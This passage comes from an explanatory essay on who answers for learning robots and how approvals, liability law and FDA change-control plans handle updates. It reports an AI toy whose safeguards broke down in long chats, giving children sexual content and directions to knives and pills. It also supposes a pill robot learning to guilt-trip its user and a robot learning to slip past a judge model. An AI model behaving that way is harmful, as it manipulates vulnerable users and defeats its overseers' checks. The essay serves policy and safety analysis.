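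A standard that imposed this duty only on makers with continuing access would give them a reason to end that access. A firm could sell a robot that learns offline and truthfully say that it can no longer change how the robot behaves. To prevent this, a standard could require the maker to state how long it will support the robot and to switch off learning when support ends.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

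There is a philosophical objection to holding makers to any of this beyond the steps. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some of what learning machines do. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
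2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The maker decides how it works, and an operator who follows the manual decides what it does.
3. A machine that learns in use acquires rules that its maker did not write, and neither maker nor operator can predict what it will do under them.
4. So neither has enough control to be responsible for that behaviour.
5. Society is not going to give up such machines.

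The argument also depends on the machine being unable to take the blame itself. If all this is right, it will be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing number of harms. The pill robot's maker, for example, would not be responsible once the robot had taught itself to use guilt.

The weak point in Matthias's argument is what "control" refers to. The maker did not control what the robot said on a particular day, but it did control whether the robot learns at home, what counts as success when it learns, which topics it may raise, and whether to sell it at all. Philosophers call this kind of reply tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but he is responsible for the crash because he could have decided not to drive. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on human choices about who answers for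 a technology, not on how complex the technology is. Accepting Matthias's conclusion would also create a bad incentive, since makers could escape responsibility by building less predictable machines.

Tracing works only if the maker could have foreseen at least the kind of harm that occurred, just as the driver knows what alcohol does. The robot's use of guilt was easily foreseeable, because a robot that gets credit for every pill taken may well try whatever works. Tracing would not cover a harm that no expert had imagined. BS 8611 therefore has a role even if nobody adopts it, because once a committee has published a list of hazards, a maker can hardly claim that nobody could have thought of them.

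Some philosophers have defended the responsibility gap against this reply. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that if programmers warn the army that an autonomous weapon may choose unexpected targets, responsibility passes to the officer who sends it into battle. But the more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. Nobody then seems to be responsible for the deaths, even though everyone involved had control over their own decisions.

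A home robot could raise a version of this problem. The maker might warn in the manual that the robot "may develop its own style", and the daughter might buy it anyway. The warning does not seem to shift much responsibility to her, because she cannot test the robot or change how it learns. The maker can do both, so the transfer of responsibility is less convincing here than in Sparrow's case.

John Danaher argues in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) that people who suffer harm often want to punish somebody who deserves it, but a maker that took every reasonable precaution may not deserve punishment. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes blame from other kinds of responsibility, including the duty to explain yourself to those affected and the duty to prevent harm.

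Matthias is probably right that sometimes nobody is to blame for what a learning robot does, but this also happens with other products. A carefully tested drug may injure one patient in a million without anyone deserving punishment, and its maker can still have to pay compensation, explain what happened and watch for further cases. Standards are mostly about explanation and prevention. They cover the maker's own conduct, which it can control even when it can't predict the robot's. Matthias's argument does count against a standard that treats every hurtful sentence from a robot as an engineer's wrongdoing.

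It also applies mainly to continued learning, because somebody decides to release each update.

### Machines that evolve

The EU's new Machinery Regulation deals with learning partly through foreseeability. Under its safety requirements, a maker's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA.

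The word "intended" is a problem because it can be read in more than one way. The pill robot's maker intended the robot to find better ways of getting people to take their pills, and using guilt is a foreseeable hazard of that, even though the maker never intended it. A stricter reading would count only the changes the maker planned, which would leave out the ones most likely to surprise people.

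Other requirements are closer to the duty of upkeep. The control system of a self-evolving machine must keep it within its defined task and movement space. The machine must be correctable at all times. Where software performs safety functions, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories of product must also have an outside assessment. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and another covers machines with such systems built in. A learned system that stops the robot's arm when a person comes close could therefore need an outside assessor. How the robot talks about pills is not a safety function in this sense, so its maker could assess that alone.

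The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether the term covers a model that no longer learns. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does. In its view, what matters under the law is what a system can do, not when it learned, and a frozen neural network still responds to new situations in ways that nobody programmed. Intertek also points out that most machine learning in use is frozen, so the rule would apply to very few products if only continued learning counted.

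The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrower reading. A frozen model evolved during training but is no longer evolving, and it is hard to see what its "intended evolution" would be. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal covered any software that performs safety functions, including all AI systems, so the later wording looks like a deliberate restriction. Intertek also sells AI assurance services, and the wider reading would bring it more work. But its practical concern is reasonable, because a frozen person-detector can fail in a dim kitchen and an outside assessor might notice a failure that the maker missed.

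The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not settle the matter. The text adopted by the European Parliament and Council amends three articles of the Machinery Regulation, but none of the changes defines self-evolving behaviour. However, the AI requirements that the Commission has to add to the regulation must reflect the AI Act's provisions on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, which would strengthen the duty of upkeep for both fixed and learning systems. The law firm Baker McKenzie expected official guidance on the regulation in 2026, which could at least show makers which reading the Commission prefers.

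### Paying for what a product learns

Suppose the robot keeps learning in its user's home and learns that she takes more pills when it repeats a reminder. One evening it reminds her to take heart pills she has already taken. She takes a second dose and ends up in hospital.

Under the EU's 1985 product liability law, a robot's maker could avoid paying damages by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on sale. That defence fits learning robots fairly well. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, largely removes it. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

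The new directive treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective has to consider how its ability to keep learning after sale affects it. The maker also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after sale if it came from software or an update within the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A maker has control if it can supply updates, directly or through another company, or if it consents to a supplier's updates. The pill robot's maker would therefore probably remain liable if an unannounced change to its rented language model caused the overdose.

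The directive's preamble comes close to answering Matthias directly. It says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The injured woman doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. This kind of liability avoids the dispute about blame because it concerns only who should bear the cost.

It also lets the court presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the woman shows that a defect is likely. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption. In most countries, makers can still argue that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. For a product that stays under their control, that knowledge includes what experts learned after it went on sale. Research published in 2028 could therefore defeat the defence for a robot that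 was sold in 2027 and that the maker still controls.

The directive covers property damage, data loss and injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. A woman could claim if she took a double dose, but probably not for feeling guilty every morning, which is the sort of harm ethical standards were written to address. Ignoring a voluntary standard also doesn't trigger the presumption of defect that follows from breaking mandatory safety rules.

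### A teddy bear with another company's model

FoloToy, a company based in Singapore, sold a teddy bear called Kumma online for $99. The bear's conversation came from another company's language model. This was OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose a different model through a web page.

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought Kumma and three other AI toys. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) report that in short conversations the bear tended to give a little information about adult topics and then change the subject. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, its safeguards broke down, and it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself.

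When running GPT-4o, Kumma also told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. When running a model from the French company Mistral, it explained how to light a match. Later reports by Landymore (*OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*) and Fox News attributed all the dangerous advice to Mistral's model. People can easily blame the wrong supplier when owners can swap models.

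PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later without disclosing the terms, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said the toymaker had violated OpenAI's policies (Michigan Public, 2025). FoloToy paused sales of all its AI toys and announced a safety audit.

| Who | Action | Authority |
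|---|---|---|
| US PIRG Education Fund | Tested the bear and published what it said | None beyond the freedom to publish |
| OpenAI | Suspended FoloToy's access to its models | Usage policies that bind its developers |
| FoloToy | Stopped sales, changed the safeguards, resumed sales | Control over its own product |
| Two US senators | Sent FoloToy questions | Their public office, though the letters compelled nothing |

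The audit took about a week. According to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025), the bear was on sale again at the same price on 27 November, and FoloToy said on its website that the toy now used Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore found two of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models among the options on the web page for the bear's owners. Neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had formally restored access, and he could not establish which model the bear used by default.

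FoloToy told Fox News that it had strengthened its filters and deployed new safety rules "through our cloud-based system". PIRG's researcher R.J. Cross thought a week was fast for such significant changes. But when PIRG tested the bear again in December, it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kinks. So FoloToy could correct its product after release, and apparently did so quickly once outsiders had embarrassed it, but it had lacked a way, or perhaps a reason, to find the problem first.

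The senators first wrote to six toymakers, according to the Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025). FoloToy replied that it worked with TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the PIP breast implant case, to test its products. In a second letter, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026), the senators asked whether TÜV Rheinland had ever tested AI products and whether FoloToy knew which tests it had performed. A toy can pass physical safety tests, such as those for loose eyes and flammable fur, without anyone having checked how it behaves in a long conversation.

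### Whom BS 8611 would have bound

Nobody had to follow BS 8611 when designing Kumma, but if FoloToy had adopted it, an ethical risk assessment could well have caught the main failure, which was foreseeable. Murray and colleagues quote an August 2025 statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions", and children talk to teddy bears for a long time. Tracing would make FoloToy responsible for releasing the bear without an hour-long test, even though the company could not predict any particular reply.

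If FoloToy had adopted BS 8611, that would not have bound OpenAI, Mistral or ByteDance, because they supplied general-purpose models and the guide is for people who design and use robots. FoloToy would also have needed a separate assessment for each model on its menu, and another when it changed the menu in November. Assessing the bear with GPT-4o would have given little evidence of whether it would explain how to light a match when running Mistral.

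OpenAI's contract was the only rule in the case that an outside party enforced, and FoloToy lost access within a day. But FoloToy was soon using another company's platform, so cutting off a toymaker does not necessarily protect the children who own its toys. Suppliers also check little in advance. Futurism reports that when PIRG signed up as a developer with several AI companies in 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked it no substantive questions. Only Anthropic asked what PIRG planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

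Consumer law might not have helped either. Unlike some competitors, FoloToy did not claim on its website to have robust safeguards for children, so an authority would have had less to call deceptive.

The supplier can change the model, while the toymaker knows that the user is a child. A standard adopted by only one of them can't provide what it needs from the other. More than 100 organisations, experts and family members complained in a letter reported by Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, that toymakers do not make clear enough which models they use. Buyers who can't find out whose model is in a toy can't tell whose promises to check.

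The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the maker needs to comply. The Omnibus allows fines for breaking this rule. The rule should apply to a robot that is high-risk because it reads people's emotions. But it no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk only as a safety component of a machine, and it is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law.

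None of this works if the maker is unknown. In November 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reported on a BBC test of a plush toy for three-year-olds. Nobody could identify the toy's maker. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. In PIRG's second round of tests, two of seven toys gave sexually explicit answers, and again the filters weakened as conversations went on (*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, Daily Voice, 2026). By early December, Amazon had removed AI toys aimed at children (*Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers*, IBTimes UK, 2026). Large retailers can remove a toy without knowing who made it, so they are an obvious place to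 require evidence of testing.

### Owners who retrain a robot

Owners also change how robots behave, often without meaning to. If a woman takes her pills only after the robot mentions her daughter, she teaches it to mention her daughter. It would be unreasonable to hold her responsible, because the maker designed the robot to learn from such responses.

A user who chooses a model from the maker's menu changes the product more deliberately, but the maker still decided which models to offer. FoloToy could have tested every option or offered only one. A parent who picked Mistral's model for Kumma had no reason to think the choice would affect what the bear said about matches.

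Deliberate retraining is harder. Suppose the daughter downloads software that the maker never approved and trains the robot on recordings of her own nagging. The maker may not know she has done this. According to Baker McKenzie, the Machinery Regulation will require people who modify machinery to assess the risk, and someone who makes a substantial modification can take on the maker's legal duties. But the regulation exempts private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use, so the daughter would probably have no such duties.

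A company that runs care homes and retrains 500 robots would be in a different position, because it acts as a business, has staff who can test the result, and affects hundreds of people who did not choose the changes. It could adopt BS 8611 itself, since under the guide's first edition, operators as well as designers should already have been able to identify what each robot had learned. If it substantially modified the robots without the maker's involvement and then put them on the market, it could also be liable in the maker's place under the Product Liability Directive.

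Makers could avoid much of this by locking their robots against retraining, but a nurse may have a good reason to retrain a robot for a deaf patient, and a locked robot may become useless when its maker closes. A better arrangement would keep hard limits, such as the cap on daily reminders, outside the part that owners can retrain, and let people change those limits only if they accept responsibility for them.

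The robot should also keep a protected record of each change to its models, including who made it and when. If the woman complained that her robot was bullying her, an investigator could use the record to check whether the behaviour dated from the factory, a supplier's update, or her daughter's recordings.

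## How can an approval stay valid when a system is updated or keeps learning?

An approval rests on evidence about one version of a product. When the product changes, someone has to work out which of that evidence still applies. Medical regulators have worked on this problem for longer than the committees that write ethical standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. AI devices don't fit that expectation well, so the FDA has developed a way to approve some changes in advance. Robot makers could use this method, along with several simpler ones.

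### Freezing the model or naming the version

A maker can freeze its model so that the original test results still describe it exactly. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for monitoring AI medical devices, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 of them by June 2026, and that makers generally lock the models once they are on the market.

A frozen model keeps its known faults, and it can also perform worse as its surroundings change. If a hospital buys beds with unusually low frames, a cleaning robot that has never encountered one may start bumping into them, even though its software is unchanged. This kind of decline is easy to miss. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that is not a reportable event.

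A less drastic method is to certify a specific version. The certificate gives the version number and ideally a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file does. A hospital can then check that its robot runs the software that passed. The certificate remains true of that version indefinitely, but it isn't evidence about the next one. If robots update themselves every month, it may soon describe software that nobody uses.

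Hashes also don't help with rented models. The maker of the pill-reminding robot cannot calculate a hash for a language model that runs on a supplier's servers. Some suppliers let customers keep using a fixed version of a model, but they eventually retire it, and the maker must then switch to a model it has not tested.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

Repeating the whole assessment after every change would be safe but very expensive, so lawmakers try to separate important changes from trivial ones. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

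Ari is the humanoid robot that offered a video call when its user looked lonely. Correcting a spelling mistake on its screen would not be a substantial change, but using it to judge job applicants' moods would be, because that is a new purpose. Replacing the model that recognises loneliness is harder to classify, because the maker may not know whether the new model has reduced compliance until it has done much of the testing that a new assessment would require.

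The manufacturer normally makes this judgment first, so it has the same incentive as a New York employer deciding whether its hiring software falls under the bias audit law. Small changes can also add up. If each of 20 updates raises a robot's failure rate by 5%, no single update looks serious, but the final rate is about 2.7 times the original (1.05^20).

The rule can also discourage improvements. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (2026) that the cost of reassessment often leads makers of medical AI to sell a static model, even when an adaptive one could keep up with changes in patients and clinical practice. One of the five authors works for Philips, which makes medical devices, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

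### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. A maker submits a three-part plan for future changes along with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

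The **description of modifications** lists the changes the maker plans. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. For example, a maker might plan to retrain its model on new scans, support another company's scanner, or improve accuracy for a particular group of patients. All changes must keep the device within its intended use. The maker also states how often changes will happen, whether a person or the software will make them, and whether every device will change in the same way or each hospital's will adapt separately. These details show whether the maker is planning updates, continued learning or both.

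The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

1. **Data management:** how the maker will collect new data, and how it will keep test data away from the people and software doing the training.
2. **Retraining:** which parts of the model can change, and what triggers retraining.
3. **Performance evaluation:** the tests, the statistics and the pass marks, all fixed in advance.
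4. **Update procedures:** how the change will reach users, how the maker will tell them about it, and how it will monitor the results.

The third component includes comparing the modified device with both the original version and the latest one. This should expose a slow decline, like the one across the 20 small updates above, which a comparison with the latest version alone could miss. If a change fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and not release the change, unless it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, in which case it may test again. A dishonest maker could abuse this exception, but it would at least have to invent a cause and record it.

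In the **impact assessment**, the maker compares the device with and without each change, discusses the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests address the risks. The maker also has to consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Those last two steps might have caught the problem with the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

The FDA's scheme would not be enough for ethical harms, however. The agency's guidance cites a definition of harm that covers injury and damage to people's health, so a robot maker borrowing the scheme would have to add ethical hazards from a list like the one in BS 8611.

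Makers do not have to submit a plan to the FDA, and the agency's guidance is not binding. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, departing from it would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the agency could seize it or seek an injunction. This is a useful model for ethical standards because makers choose whether to commit to a plan and are then held to it.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has already been through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it identifies) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears). Its developers kept each patient's data in only one dataset, so the model could not score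 well by recognising someone from its training. They also checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

### How much learning a plan allows

The FDA will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that makers limit how far such changes can go. But an authorised plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning" or for replacing the model at will, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. If the pill robot needed the FDA's authorisation, its supplier could not simply swap the language model overnight. The maker would have to include such swaps in its plan and test each new model before customers received it.

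Plans have had little testing on this kind of model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls them the standout feature of the FDA's system, but reported in April 2026 that the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device. In August the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

Few makers use the plans at all. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them in 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The public can't always see what is in them, either. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives the share of plans with public information on each of four elements:

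| Element | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the maker will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Other counts are higher, though even at the highest rate, five in six devices had no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, counted 30 among 295 devices cleared in 2025. Together these would give 58 plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three, so the researchers must have counted differently.

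Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was discouraging makers. One possible reason, according to Freyer and colleagues, is that a plan covers only changes the maker can predict when applying for approval, and makers of innovative devices often can't predict them. How much freedom a plan gives also depends on what the regulator will accept. Still, interest is spreading, and in August 2026 an international forum of medical device regulators finalised principles for countries that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

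### The AI Act's exemption for planned changes

The AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Ordinary updates can also be exempt, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

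| | FDA plan | AI Act exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the plan before sale | The FDA | An outside body for some products, but often only the maker |
| How much detail it needs | Guidance covers each part | The Act does not specify |
| What happens after an unplanned change | Usually a new application, if the change is significant | A new assessment, if the change is substantial |

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a maker must define the permitted changes. A maker might write that its model "may improve with experience" and argue that it had determined every later change in advance. The FDA would probably reject that sentence because nobody could test it. But under the AI Act, makers of many sensitive systems, such as hiring tools, assess their own conformity, so the sentence might go unread outside the company until something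 went wrong.

The Act also has a rule on feedback loops, which occur when a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Makers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into the learning. For example, a cleaning robot that avoids crowded bays gathers little data about them, gets no better at cleaning them, and so keeps avoiding them. The pill robot's guilt-tripping is also a loop, because the robot learns to do it more each time it works. But a robot that pressures all its users equally may not be biased in the Act's sense, so the rule might not cover it.

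Makers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, check that the system still complies, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council replaced the template with guidance due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for sensitive uses begin. The Omnibus did not change the definition of a substantial modification or the exemption for planned changes.

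### Limits that learning cannot change

No plan can list everything a robot might learn, but a limit set outside the learned part, like the cap on the force of the pill robot's arm, still applies whatever the robot learns. For example, an assessor who has approved a cap on a cleaning robot's speed does not have to approve it again each time the robot finds a new route.

Users can sometimes add behaviours safely in a similar way. Farrell and colleagues describe Care-O-bot, a domestic robot whose users could create new behaviours from existing building blocks. Researchers verified properties of the robot's decision-making with model checking, which searches a system's possible states for one that breaks a rule. They also provided support for verifying the behaviours that users added. This worked because the robot's behaviour came from explicit rules.

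A fixed limit can fail to protect people after something else changes. A robot travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, that is half a metre. If the maker fits a heavier water tank and the braking rate halves, the robot needs 1 metre. The speed cap still works, but a robot that starts braking half a metre from a patient will now hit her.

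IEEE 7009 covers what a system does when it fails. Its scope includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and instructions for improving systems that score poorly. A designer has to decide what the robot should do after a failure, give it a way to detect the failure, and show that the response works.

That first decision can be hard. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines without GPS. If it loses its signal, it is supposed to retrace its path and land, because dropping to the ground could damage it or, at worst, start a fire. Stopping makes sense for many wheeled robots, but a cleaning robot that stops in a hospital corridor could block a team rushing to a cardiac arrest. Pulling over can also be the wrong response, as in the robotaxi case that Yang and colleagues discuss.

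Fail-safe design also depends on detecting a failure. A robot can detect a dead sensor or a lost connection, but if it makes its user feel guilty, there is no fault to detect, because all its parts are working and she is taking her pills.

### A plan for a hospital cleaner that learns

nextVac, the fictional maker of a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals, originally specified that its robot would not learn. If it changed its mind, it could write a short change control plan like this one. The entries and figures are invented.

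| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| First change: routes | Every night, each robot adjusts its own route and timetable to suit its ward |
| Second change: person detector | At most four times a year, nextVac retrains the detector and updates every robot |
| Changes outside the plan | Higher speed, access to new rooms, speech, new uses of camera images, and any change to the emergency stop |
| Test data | Images from hospitals that supplied no training images |
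| Test for a new route | A simulation of 200 recorded busy periods; if the robot would block a bed or fire door even once, it keeps its old route |
| Test for a new detector | 3,000 staged encounters with dummies and no contact; misses no more people than the original or current version, with separate results for wheelchair users and people on the floor |
| Ethical check | No bay gets over 10% more night-time noise than the ward's average |
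| Combined effect | Before release, nextVac tests the new detector with routes that robots have learned on ten wards |
| Release | Ten robots for two weeks, then the rest; each hospital receives a plain description of the change |
| Monitoring | Four incidents in a week across the fleet pause all learning and trigger an investigation |
| Reversal | nextVac can restore the previous detector and routes within 24 hours |

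The plan needs separate tests for route changes, which are continued learning, and new detectors, which are updates. An engineer can supervise 3,000 encounters four times a year, but not every night on every ward, so the nightly test is automatic and the robot falls back on yesterday's route if the new one fails.

The ethical check is there because a robot that learns to avoid interruptions could end up doing its noisiest work beside the sickest patients, since those who are unconscious can't complain about noise or press the pause button. This would cause no accidents and might even reduce complaints. A team could anticipate the problem with an ethical risk assessment, then express it as a number that the robot can measure.

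nextVac would also have to revisit the simple log in its original specification. No medical regulator would normally review a plan for a floor cleaner, so the plan would bind nextVac only through a contract or the company's own advertising.

### Tying a claim to what happens in use

UL 4600, a US safety standard first published in 2020 and written mainly for driverless vehicles, provides a way to keep checking an approval after release. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. The maker attaches safety performance indicators to the claims in this argument. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and if the product crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt.

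For example, nextVac might claim that its robots touch a person or block an emergency route no more than once in 10,000 hours. If the robots do so more often, part of the safety case is probably false, and nextVac has to correct the robot or the argument even if nobody was hurt. With yearly surveillance audits alone, the problem could go unnoticed for months. But UL 4600 does not specify what rate nextVac should claim.

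Setting the threshold takes some arithmetic, because incidents vary from week to week by chance. Suppose nextVac has 250 robots that each work 40 hours a week, or 10,000 hours in all, and expects one incident a week. If incidents are independent and happen at a steady average rate λ, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k incidents is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

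With λ = 1, the chance of four or more incidents in a week is 1.9%, so an alarm set at four will sound falsely about once every 53 weeks. If an update triples the true rate to three a week, that chance rises to 35%, and the alarm takes an average of 2.8 weeks to sound. By then the robots will have caused eight or nine incidents on average, when nextVac would normally expect about three. The alarm also has an 18% chance of still being silent after four weeks.

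| Alarm sounds at | False alarms at the normal rate | Average wait if the rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents a week | One every 12 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| 4 incidents a week | One a year | 2.8 weeks |
| 5 incidents a week | One every 5 years | 5.4 weeks |
| 6 incidents a week | One every 32 years | 11.9 weeks |

Smaller increases take longer to detect. If the rate only doubles, an alarm set at four takes an average of seven weeks to go off. nextVac could add up the excess over several weeks, which usually catches a modest but lasting increase sooner than judging each week separately.

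It could also count near misses. If there are normally 20 near misses for every incident, an alarm set at 30 near misses a week would also go off falsely about once a year, but it would detect a doubling in the first week about 96% of the time. This works only if near misses and incidents rise together. An update could easily break that connection, for example if the robot began to keep further away from most people but failed to see those on the floor.

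### Deception and dependence are harder to count

The alarm suits collisions because the robot can record each one, nextVac knows roughly how many to expect, and each collision is a separate event. Deception and dependence usually have none of these features. For example, a child doesn't start to believe that a teddy bear loves her at a specific moment, and nobody knows how many children normally believe this.

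Users also may not report the harm. Suppose pill robots seriously upset one user a week, but only one in ten of those users tells the maker. If the number of upset users tripled to three a week, the maker would expect one complaint roughly every three weeks, and an alarm set at four complaints a week would take about 70 years to sound. The maker could lower the threshold, but then the alarm could sound just because people had become more willing to complain. A newspaper article about manipulative robots, for example, might double the number of complaints without any change in the robots.

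The figures a maker already collects can make a user's growing dependence on a robot look like success. An increasingly dependent user talks to the robot more, gives it better ratings and seldom cancels her subscription.

Surveys can help, though slowly. If 10% of users felt pressured by their robot before an update and 20% did afterwards, the maker would need to question about 200 users each time for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A firm with 500 robots would have to question 40% of its customers twice. The questions would also have to measure pressure properly, and psychologists have not agreed how to do that. It would also help to hold the update back from some users, because otherwise the maker could not tell whether the update or something else, such as a lonely winter, had caused the change.

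Makers can instead monitor some possible causes of harm. A robot can track how often it mentions a family member, how many reminders it gives, or how long a child talks to it after bedtime. These measures work well for triggering an alarm, but they only suggest that harm may be occurring.

### Small firms

Much of the cost of all this doesn't depend on how many robots a firm sells. If each staged encounter takes two minutes, nextVac's 3,000 encounters take 100 hours for every new detector, whether nextVac has ten customers or 10,000. Most makers of medical AI have only one product to spread such costs over. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 67.8% of 740 makers had a single authorised device.

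Small fleets also produce less information. With 25 robots instead of 250, nextVac would expect one incident every ten weeks. It could apply the same alarm to ten-week periods, but would take an average of 28 weeks to notice that the rate had tripled. A small firm therefore pays more per robot for slower monitoring.

Dabek and colleagues thought that makers with different levels of experience could generally manage the FDA's authorisation process. Under the Digital Omnibus, smaller firms can use a simplified form for the AI Act's technical documentation, and some can simplify parts of their quality management. This reduces paperwork but doesn't supply the missing incident data. Makers of similar robots could pool their data and share a library of test scenes, although they would have to agree on what counts as an incident and trust each other to report honestly. A firm that lacks the resources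 for any of this can still freeze its model, use fixed limits and release fewer updates.

### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

A more serious objection is that the developer usually decides what counts as passing. nextVac chose the 3,000 encounters, the 10% limit on noise and the alarm at four incidents. Raising the alarm threshold to six would nearly eliminate false alarms, which nextVac could present as an improvement. But nextVac would then take almost 12 weeks to notice that incidents had tripled, and the robots would have caused about 36 by that time.

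The FDA reviews a maker's pass marks before authorising a plan, but it does not supply a standard set. Developers increasingly use one language model to judge another's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges, and proposes that makers obtain an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge selected. The same problem would arise if the pill robot's maker used a second model to screen reminders for emotional pressure. The robot could learn which kinds of pressure the second model misses, and each new version would pass more easily than the last.

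Developers can reasonably argue that nobody else knows enough to choose the numbers, since they at least have test results. A committee that set an acceptable incident rate today for hospital cleaning robots that learn would be guessing. Too strict a limit could keep a useful robot off the market, while too lenient a limit would let developers use the official standard to excuse a bad one.

Even if developers choose their own thresholds, a standard could require them to set those thresholds before testing, publish them, and explain any later change. It could also bar them from accepting a version that performs worse than the original, a rule that requires no outside knowledge of the right threshold. Where several makers sell similar robots, a committee could use their combined records to set a minimum.

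Buyers can also set some limits. A hospital knows how many blocked corridors it can tolerate, and could write that number into its contract with nextVac and bar nextVac from raising the alarm threshold without the hospital's consent. The woman with the pill robot lacks that bargaining power, so someone else would have to set the limits for her.
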